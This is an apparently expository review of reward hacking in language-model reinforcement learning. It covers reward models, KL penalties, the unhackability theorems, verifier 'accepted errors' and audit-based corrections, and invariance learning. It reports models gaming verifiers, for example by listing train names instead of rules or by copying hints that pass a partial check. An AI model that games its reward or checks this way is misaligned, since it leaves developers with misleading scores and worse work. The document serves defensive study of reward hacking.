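# Defending a reward signal against shortcuts nobody has identified yet

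## Reward signals, shortcuts and how training finds them

Developers usually finish training a large language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, an automatic judge scores each answer, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward. The true reward is the quality the developers want, which training cannot observe directly. Because the two rarely match exactly, training sometimes finds a shortcut, which is a way to get a high proxy reward without that quality. Reward hacking is training that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

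Developers know many shortcuts and watch for them, such as long or flattering answers, which tend to score better than they deserve. An unidentified shortcut is one that nobody defending the reward knows about when training starts, so nobody can write a penalty for it, and tests for known faults will miss it. A defence has to rely on something more general, such as how developers collect data and fit the reward, or how far they let training run before someone checks the results.

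In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The reference policy is the same model before reward training, and the trained model is compared with it.

### Reward models and verifiers

Most requests people make to a chatbot have no answer key. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of explaining opportunity cost. An explanation can be clear or muddled, but no simple program can tell which. Developers therefore have people, or another AI model, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score.

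The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952, connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to minimize the average of −log P over the data, where P is the probability the formula gives to the judge's actual choice. For a single pair, −log P is 0.13 if the model scores the judge's choice two points above the alternative, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

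Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting it to human preferences is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected answers' features. Any feature that tends to be higher in the chosen answer can gain weight, whether or not it made the answer better. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbots. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and recommended checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the longer answer, which was also the correct one. No fitting method can separate the effects of accuracy, length and caution using this pair alone. Length is a spurious feature if it goes with high scores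 in the data without making answers better.

The regression data also do not constrain the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair, which matters for defence.

A verifier checks something definite, so the reward doesn't depend on human taste. Lambert gives two examples. In the first, the model sums the primes below 20, and a program extracts its final answer and compares it with 77. In the second, the model writes a function for Fibonacci numbers, which must return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The reward is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. This training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The check can still cover less than the task. A function that looks up those three inputs in a table and returns nonsense for every other number would pass all three tests.

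Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call wrong answers that the verifier accepts "accepted errors". The average reward is the probability that an answer is accepted, so training can raise it by producing more correct answers or more accepted errors. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while accepted errors rise from 5% to 20%. Correct answers have dropped from 45% to 40%, but the training curve shows only the rise in acceptance. Moya and colleagues also proved that it is impossible to tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong.

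Some verifiers are language models, and these have some of the same problems as reward models. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of verifiers for mathematics, checked for exploitation by sampling 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint and having OpenAI's GPT-4o judge the answers. The models being trained learned to exploit verifiers that the researchers had fine-tuned for the job, and the reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts. This instability did not appear with a rule-based verifier.

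### Raising the score under a KL penalty

In each cycle of reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model or verifier scores the answers, and an update shifts probability towards the answers that scored well. The updated policy then answers the next batch. Nothing in this cycle keeps the policy's answers similar to the ones people compared to train the reward model, so developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference policy.

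Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of that movement. In words: draw answers from the current policy, take for each one the logarithm of how many times likelier the current policy makes it than the reference policy does, and average the results. In symbols, if π(y) is the current policy's probability of answer y to a given prompt and π₀(y) is the reference policy's,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

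where the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. It grows large when the new policy puts much of its probability on answers that used to be rare. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training then maximizes

average score under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The developer chooses β. A larger value keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase the score. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, not on whether the change is harmful.

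This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used as the basis of a training method:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. The best policy by this standard therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. At β = 0.5, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds by about 7, and at β = 0.2 by about 148.

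### A list in place of a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a shortcut of this kind in language models that people were already using. They gave the models puzzles that describe some trains and their cars, state which trains go east and which go west, and ask for a general rule. In the simplest case, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier checks only whether the answer assigns the right direction to every train in the puzzle, so an answer that just states that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west also passes. Some models submitted exactly that. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced a less obvious version, phrased as a rule whose condition was a long list of individually named cars.

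To tell rules from lists of names, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and ran the same answer again. Only a rule, such as one about red cars, still works after the renaming.

Across 1,000 puzzles, the small model GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed the original check but failed after renaming, while the full GPT-5 gave four. More than nine in ten of all the shortcuts counted were in the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when given more computing time, with none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models trained without RLVR took none.

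That last comparison is weaker than it looks. OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so the researchers had to presume which of its models had gone through RLVR, and two of the open Olmo 3 models, which certainly had, took no shortcuts either. A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one against the original check and one against the check with renamed objects. In the first run, the two rewards rose together until around step 250, then the original reward kept rising while the renamed one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one type of puzzle and one fairly small model, but it shows that what the verifier failed to check was enough to produce the behaviour. The train puzzles are a counterexample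 to Lambert's description of models as robust to over-optimization in domains with checks like these, at least where the check covers less than the task.

Testing a model may not reveal shortcuts that a later version will take. In the comparison, Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles, but Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same training setup with a longer stretch of reinforcement learning, took 13.

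### Named, unnamed and nearly absent

How much a defender can do depends on what the training data contain. The easiest shortcuts to defend against are those already identified. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys many of these, including wordiness, agreement with the user and showy formatting. A defender who knows the feature can measure it, balance the data so that it no longer predicts the label, or subtract its estimated effect from the score. These fixes may take a lot of work.

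A shortcut that nobody has identified can still vary in the training data. Suppose annotators slightly prefer answers that begin by restating the question, and nobody has noticed. The comparisons still include answers with and without the restatement, and the preference may be stronger in one group of annotators than in another. Some pairs may also contain equally good answers that differ in little besides the restatement. A statistical method can use this variation to lower the feature's weight without anyone identifying the feature.

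Other shortcuts hardly occur in the data at all. Few or no comparisons constrain the score of an answer that uses one, so the reward model extrapolates the score from quite different answers. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which a language model builds text) because an accident of reward-model training gave those tokens a high score. Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimization pushes the policy toward just these kinds of answers, which the data barely covers. Reweighting or balancing the existing comparisons does little here, because almost none of them contain such answers. Unless the defender generates the missing answers first, the policy in training will be the first to produce them on any scale.

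### One answer in ten thousand

A shortcut can take over even if it is nearly absent at first. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary, useful answer 9,999 times out of 10,000 and a worthless type of answer the other time. The reward model scores every ordinary answer 0 but mistakenly scores the worthless one 2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores translate to a predicted 88% chance that a judge would prefer the worthless answer to an ordinary one.

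At β = 0.2, the optimum multiplies the weight of the worthless type by exp(2/0.2), or about 22,000, and leaves the weight of ordinary answers unchanged, since exp(0) is 1. The worthless type then has a weight of about 2.20, against 0.9999 for everything else, so its share of the probability is 2.20/3.20, or about 69%. At β = 0.5, the factor is only about 55 and the share is about 0.5%.

| β | Factor for the worthless type | Its share at the optimum | Average score | KL divergence (nats) |
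|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 786 | 7% | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 22,026 | 69% | 1.38 | 5.71 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 9.21 |

The share rises abruptly as β falls, passing one half at a β of about 0.217. A developer who lowers β from 0.3 to 0.2, hoping for somewhat better answers, therefore goes from a model with a minor flaw to an unusable one. Meanwhile, the average score the developer sees rises from 0.15 to 1.38.

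Testing the reference policy beforehand would probably not help. A sample of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing no worthless ones. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing one would need about 30,000 answers, and would then have to recognize it as worthless despite its high score. Training routinely draws that many samples. Lambert puts the reinforcement-learning stage of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, at 31,000 prompts. With one answer to each, the worthless type would appear about three times even if the policy never changed. Each appearance earns a high score and makes the next more likely, so three may be enough for such answers to start becoming more common.

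The example assumes that training reaches the optimum. A real run stops after a limited number of steps and may stop before the rare type has spread.

### The gold-reward experiments

The classic measurements of reward hacking date from 2022 and used models of the GPT-3 generation. Tracking the true reward throughout training would have been too expensive at the time, because it required an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

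They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

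reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how fast further optimization reduces it. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). The researchers chose that formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

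Gao and colleagues expected that the gold score fell, rather than levelling off, mainly because the reward model failed on answers unlike its training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the data, so the proxy learns that longer is better without limit, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the data. Even a familiar feature such as length can therefore cause harm in a range the comparisons never covered. Noise in the proxy can slow the rise in true reward without causing a fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues proved that it still rises if the true reward is also normally distributed.

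The gold model was itself a model, with the same architecture as its proxies, so the experiments leave out any gap between what human judges choose and what they want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to measure how much additional comparisons help. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy made possible. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of log M. Their measurements barely distinguish this from growth in line with log M, but they clearly rule out growth as fast as the square root of M. The theoretical ceiling they derived also rises slowly. If every answer in the data is relevant to every prompt, 500 times as many comparisons raise it by less than 40%.

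With more data, some things that were nearly absent from the comparisons do begin to vary. If the comparisons are drawn from the reference policy, as theirs were, 600 pairs would most likely contain no example of the worthless type that appears once in 10,000 answers, while 300,000 pairs would contain about 60. But a type 100 times rarer would probably still be missing from the larger set. At β = 0.2, it would need a score of only 3, instead of 2, to make up 77% of the optimum's answers.

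## What the reward signal cannot reveal and what independent checks add

Someone defending a reward has to decide early what to guarantee and how much independent labelling to pay for. The strongest guarantee is that raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward, but almost no proxy for language models can meet this. Weaker guarantees are possible, but they require either assumptions about where the proxy is wrong or information about correctness from outside the reward.

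### Proxies that are safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with each clean room worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. Roughly, a proxy can leave out details and remain unhackable as long as those details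 together matter no more than any single detail it includes.

The robot has only eight possible plans, but a language model gives each answer a probability that can change by any small amount, which makes the condition much stricter. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The proxy ranks the answers correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1 on both rewards. But a policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst 60% of the time averages 1.2 on the proxy and only 0.8 on the true reward.

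Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is nearly universal. Suppose a set of policies contains some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to its own. If the true reward varies across the set, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, and therefore useless, or if it ranks all the policies in the same order as the true reward. For a single prompt, a proxy that gives the same ranking is just the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best achievable reward and the set of all nearly deterministic policies, so a defender cannot avoid the result by considering only well-trained models.

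*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about agents that plan using inaccurate predictions of their actions' outcomes, gives a geometric reason in a newer proof. At any policy, there is one direction of change that raises the proxy fastest and one that raises the true reward fastest. Wherever these directions differ, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If they are the same at every policy, the two rewards always rank policies the same way.

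The theorem does not cover a finite set of policies, such as ten saved models from which a developer will choose one. For these sets, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* made a small correction to this result, adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line. Here each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. For a single prompt, the coordinates are the answer probabilities. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so any proxy is equivalent to the true reward, the reverse of it, or constant. Two points always lie on a line, so the corrected result does not apply to a choice between two models.

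Even where it applies, the finite result helps a defender little. Its proof starts from the true reward and gradually alters it until two policies of different value become tied, so a developer could use this method only if they already had the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward ever rank two policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is small or training is unlikely to reach those policies. This includes cases where excellent behaviour earns little proxy reward, such as a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change.

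A defender could therefore offer a weaker guarantee. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* relaxes its definition by ignoring small disagreements, and a similar approach works for rewards. If the average proxy and true rewards differ by at most B for every policy, then any change that raises the proxy lowers the true reward by at most 2B. But "every policy" includes one that always gives the single answer the proxy gets most wrong, so B has to cover the error on every possible answer. Fitting a reward model controls only the average error on the kinds of answer in the data, which is a much weaker constraint.

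### Average error before and after optimization

In the earlier example, a worthless type of answer appears once in 10,000 answers and scores 2, while ordinary answers score 0. Suppose the correct score is 0 for ordinary answers and −1 for the worthless type. The average error over the reference policy's answers is then only 0.0003. About one comparison in 5,000 would include a worthless answer, so the mistake could change the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by at most 0.02 percentage points.

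At β = 0.2, where the optimal policy gives the worthless answer 69% of the time, the average error is 2.06 and the true reward has fallen from about 0 to −0.69. The general relationship follows from the formula for the optimum:

average error after optimization = average over the reference policy of w(y) · |error(y)|, with w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

For the worthless answer, the weight w is about 6,900. To keep the average error below 0.1 after optimization in this example, the average error before optimization would have to be below about 0.000015. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates reward models by their exponentially weighted error. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that good accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because optimization can concentrate on the answers whose scores are most inflated.

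More data from the starting policy may not solve the problem. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model fitted to that policy's answers gives inconsistent estimates for the updated policy, meaning they may not approach the right values however much data there is. This is one reason to refit the reward model during training.

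### Corrupted rewards and second opinions

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies how well an agent can do when some of the rewards it observes are wrong. In the paper's model, the agent moves between states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption rule turns the true reward into the one the agent observes. For example, a household robot's reward sensor might short-circuit in the shower and report the maximum reward there.

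Regret is the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with the best agent that knows all the facts. If every true reward and every corruption rule is possible, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each possible world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption rule changes so that the observations stay the same. Because the agent observes the same things in both worlds, it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. For example, a robot that suspects its reward for being in the shower is corrupt could bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one.

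Some assumption is therefore necessary. Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption that observed and true rewards never differ by more than a small amount, because all their examples violated it. They assumed instead that only a limited number of states are corrupt, that the agent can go to any state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful. Two corrupt states were still enough to make both an agent that maximizes the observed reward and one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward fail. With 100 states that might be corrupt, each agent's long-run regret can reach 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

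An agent can identify true rewards more reliably if it can learn about a state's reward without being in that state, for instance from an occasional careful human evaluation. If at most q states corrupt the agent's observations, it can learn a state's true reward by observing that state from one known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. When q = 1, observations from three different states are enough, because at least two must be correct and will agree.

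The majority vote works only if errors depend on where the agent observes from and not on what it observes. Three graders who all overrate long answers would outvote one who grades correctly. For a language model's reward, extra opinions help only to the extent that their errors differ from the reward's.

### Identical records, different correct answers

Moya and colleagues used a similar pair of worlds to prove that the training record cannot show which accepted answers are wrong. Their record includes every prompt, answer and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and lacks only a judgement of correctness other than the verifier's. They assumed that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so only the accepted answers are in doubt.

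Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are wrong in another, but training starts with the same model and makes the same random choices in both. At the first step, the policy gives the same answer to the same prompt, the verifier returns the same verdict, and the model gets the same update. Every later step also matches, so the training records are identical, because they don't depend on whether the accepted answers are correct. A detector that uses only the record will therefore raise the alarm equally often in both worlds. If it catches 90% of the runs with accepted errors, it also raises a false alarm in 90% of the runs without any.

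Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not help to locate them. If we divide the accepted answers into correct and wrong in any way and then swap the labels, both versions contain errors and produce the same record. A detector that sees only this record gives the same verdicts in both. Each verdict is right in one version and wrong in the other, so the detector's error rate is at least 50% in at least one of them.

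The swap also means that no controller using only the record can guarantee selective control, which is Moya and colleagues' term for making accepted errors less likely without making correct answers less likely. Such a controller makes the same adjustment in both versions, so if it makes accepted errors less likely in one, it makes correct answers less likely in the other.

Several common safeguards have this limitation. A KL penalty limits the change in the probability of accepted errors. At a divergence of K nats from the reference policy, the change is at most √(K/2), or ten percentage points for K = 0.02. But the penalty does not depend on which accepted answers are wrong, so it cannot guarantee that the change is in the right direction. Moya and colleagues used a toy policy to test a penalty on the steepness of the reward. Without the penalty, training achieved selective control at every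 recorded time under one labelling and never under the swapped one. With the strongest penalty, it never did so under the first labelling and did so less than a quarter of the time under the swapped one. A penalty that holds two accepted answers at their original relative probability can do harm if one of them is wrong and the policy has already moved towards the correct one, because it pulls the policy back.

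These results show that no detector can be guaranteed to work regardless of what the correct answers are. A detector can still succeed on a particular task if its designer knows something about correctness that the verifier does not check. In the train puzzles, for example, renaming the objects exposed the shortcut because a real rule does not depend on the names. Learning which features to ignore is similarly limited when all the data come from one source.

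### How accepted errors spread

Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the hacked share, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). Over a short stretch of training, it falls if

p · (rise in q) > (1 − q) · (rise in p).

For example, suppose that p is 80%, q is 30% and acceptance rises by two percentage points, which alone would add 1.4 points to correctness. If the hacked share also rises by one point, that subtracts 0.8 points, so correctness still improves. If it rises by three points, that subtracts 2.4 points, so correctness falls.

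The reward itself does not favour errors over correct answers. Since every accepted answer earns the same reward, the exact optimum under a KL penalty multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, and the hacked share for each prompt stays where it was. Actual training gets there, if at all, through many small changes to parameters that affect many answers at once, and these changes can favour errors. Moya and colleagues derived a formula for this effect, assuming exact gradients and continuous training:

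growth of log(errors/correct) = p(1 − p) · [(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q · ‖s_E − s_C‖²].

Here s_E, s_C and s_R are the gradients of the log-probabilities of accepted errors, correct answers and rejected answers, respectively. Each gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that increases that group's probability fastest.

The last term, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so the more common they are, the more they reinforce themselves. The first term, leakage, can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. For example, if rejected answers are badly formatted, correct ones are fairly well formatted and accepted errors are the best formatted, learning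 to format answers well would help the accepted errors most.

In the simplest case, with one answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each, the growth rate is (1 − p) × (probability of the error − probability of the correct answer). So the accepted answer that is already more common grows relative to the other.

Moya and colleagues tested the formula on a toy policy with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. The acceptance rate started at two thirds and rose throughout. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose too. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Even with the starting share fixed at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected answers could make correctness fall early, fall late or keep rising. A defender therefore cannot predict the outcome from the initial share of errors alone.

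### Correcting the update with audits

An audit provides the missing information, an independent and more reliable judgement of whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues developed projected audit correction, which uses these judgements to adjust each training update:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the acceptance probability, from the verifier's verdicts.
2. Audit some of the accepted answers and compute h, the gradient of the probability of the errors found.
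3. Remove the part of h that points along g, leaving h′ = h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) · g.
4. Update the model in the direction g − λh′, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The third step is the projection. Without it, subtracting h could also suppress correct answers, since they share parameters with the errors. The projection leaves only the part of h at right angles to g, so subtracting that part does not slow the rise in acceptance at that moment. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so whatever the correction takes from the errors goes to the correct answers.

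For a model with two parameters, let g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the audits have found all the errors. Ordinary training moves along g and raises acceptance at a rate of 1, with 0.6 from errors and 0.4 from correct answers. The projection leaves h′ = (0, 0.8), so with λ = 1 the update is (1, −0.8). Acceptance still rises at a rate of 1, but errors now fall slightly, at a rate of 0.6 − 0.64 = −0.04, while correct answers rise at 1.04. Subtracting all of h instead would make acceptance rise at only 0.4 and correct answers at 0.8.

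The correction must be strong enough to reverse the growth of errors. In the example, any λ below about 0.94 only slows that growth. If h points exactly along g, the projection leaves nothing, so the correction has no effect.

Moya and colleagues proved that accepted errors become less likely and correct answers more likely whenever λ‖h′‖² is greater than h · g. They also bounded the hacked share over a period of training:

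q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here D is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's reward pushes towards errors, and κ measures how much useful direction remains after the projection. The effect of the initial errors fades, but a constant push can sustain some errors indefinitely. For example, with D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, the bound approaches 5%.

For unidentified shortcuts, the theorem's critical assumption is that the audited set includes every accepted error to which the policy gives any probability during the period. Partial coverage can also work if suppressing the audited errors continues to suppress the others as the policy changes. Random audits are another option, provided every accepted answer has a known, positive chance of being audited. Weighting each detected error by the inverse of that chance then gives the right h on average. With a 25% audit rate,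 each detected error counts four times. At very low rates, the weights become so large that a single update may go in the wrong direction.

### The digit task

Moya and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small open language model. Each prompt gives six digits, each a 1 or a 2, and a table for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 22, the correct result for 121121 is 212221212221. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the result. Each prompt also contains a hint that gets those two digits right but has at least one mistake in the first ten, so the verifier accepts a wrong answer if the model copies the hint.

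The researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. They then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 16 answers in each and no KL penalty. The results below come from prompts not used in training and are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
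| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | None | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | Half | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With projected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | All | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With unprojected correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

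Ordinary training looks as successful as any of the corrected runs when judged by acceptance alone. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers kept most of the benefit of full auditing and took about 72 audits per run instead of 293.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the audits rather than the projection. The correction without the projection did at least as well by the end, and the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. With full auditing, though, the projected version learned faster, reaching 85% correct after five rounds, against 66% without the projection. A team that finds the projection hard to implement could start with the simpler correction.

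### Shortcuts that no audit has sampled

The hint-copying shortcut was easy to defend against because it was common before reinforcement learning began, the audits were always right, and any accepted answer could be audited, even at the lower audit rates. The experiment did not test larger models, open-ended tasks, incorrect audits, or shortcuts that appear only late in training.

A new shortcut may be too rare for a modest number of audits to find. If audits sample accepted answers at random, the chance of missing it depends on how common it is:

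| Shortcut's share of accepted answers | Chance that 72 audits miss it | Audits for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | 29 |
| 1% | 48% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 93% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

The correction has no direct information about a shortcut until an audit finds an example of it. Audits of other errors may help if the new shortcut resembles those errors. In the toy experiments, auditing a fixed part of the errors also reduced the rest, but all the errors had similar features. Accepted errors remained common when the audited part was small. Moya and colleagues did not test a new shortcut that had little in common with the audited errors.

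Audits become more likely to find a shortcut as it spreads. Once 5% of accepted answers use it, 60 random audits have about a 95% chance of including at least one example. A defender who keeps auditing throughout training can therefore promise to limit how far a shortcut spreads before someone sees it, provided it does not spread too quickly between audits. The same number of audits before training would not support that promise.

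Defenders can also audit some answers more often than others, such as those that look unlike earlier ones. This works as long as every accepted answer has some chance of being audited. If defenders exclude a type of answer because it seems safe, they might miss a shortcut in it, however many other answers they audit.

The auditor also has to recognize the error. On the digit task, this means checking all 12 digits. For code, testing the program on new inputs could expose a function that only looks up the expected answers, but rerunning the verifier's own tests would add nothing.

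## Learning what to ignore from several data sources

Preference data usually come from several sources. Different groups of annotators judge different batches over many months, and the prompts range from coding to medical advice. Developers often pool and shuffle everything before fitting a reward model, which discards useful information about where each judgment came from. A feature that makes answers better should predict the judges' choices about equally well in every batch, while a spurious feature may predict them well in one batch and badly in another. Invariance learning treats each source as a separate "environment" and fits a model that relies on the stable features, without anyone having to identify the unstable ones.

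*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced its version of the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so a classifier can label most of the photographs correctly from the background alone, then fail on a cow at the beach. But if 80% of the cows photographed in one country are in pastures, and 90% in another, the difference shows that the background is an unreliable clue.

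### The gradient penalty

Let R_e(r) be the average loss of a reward model r on the comparisons from source e. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a model whose final step is the best possible one for every source at once. The practical version tests a single adjustment, which is to multiply all the scores by a common factor w:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(r) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · r) at w = 1)² ].

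The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is the gradient penalty, and λ sets its strength. If a small change in w would reduce the loss on some source, the gradient for that source is not zero, and the penalty raises the total loss.

Suppose a feature predicts choices more strongly in source 2 than in source 1, so no single weight suits both. A weight between the two ideal values is too large for source 1, where shrinking the scores would reduce the loss, and too small for source 2, where stretching them would reduce it. The penalty disappears only if the model gives the feature no weight. If a feature has the same link to the label in both sources, one weight suits both, and the model can use the feature without a penalty.

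### A worked example

Suppose two equally large data sources contain comparisons between pairs of answers. In every comparison, one answer is more accurate, and one (perhaps the same one) begins by restating the question. Judges in both sources choose the more accurate answer 75% of the time. They choose the restating answer 80% of the time in source 1 and 90% in source 2. Whether the chosen answer restates the question does not depend on whether it is the more accurate one. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses these percentages for abstract features.

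If a score uses one feature and gives the answer that has it a lead of a points, the slope is

a · (σ(a) − p),

where σ(a) is the Bradley-Terry probability that a judge chooses that answer and p is the actual share of judges who choose it in the source. The slope is zero only if the lead is zero or the prediction is right for that source.

Ordinary fitting on the pooled data adds log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 points for accuracy. Judges choose the restating answer 85% of the time on average, so restating the question adds log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 points. The pooled model therefore scores an inaccurate answer that restates the question higher than an accurate one that does not. For restating alone, the slope is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 in source 1 and −0.087 in source 2.

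| Features used | Lead for accuracy | Lead for restating | Slopes in the two sources | Loss, summed over sources | Penalty at λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, pooled fit | 1.10 | 1.73 | 0.058, −0.058 | 0.71 | 67 |
| Restating only | 0 | 1.73 | 0.087, −0.087 | 0.85 | 150 |
| Accuracy only | 1.10 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1.12 | 0 |

Accuracy alone has the highest loss of the three but by far the lowest total. The only other combination of leads with no penalty ignores both features, and its loss is 1.39. At λ = 10,000, the exact optimum still gives restating a lead of about 0.02 points, which shrinks further as λ grows.

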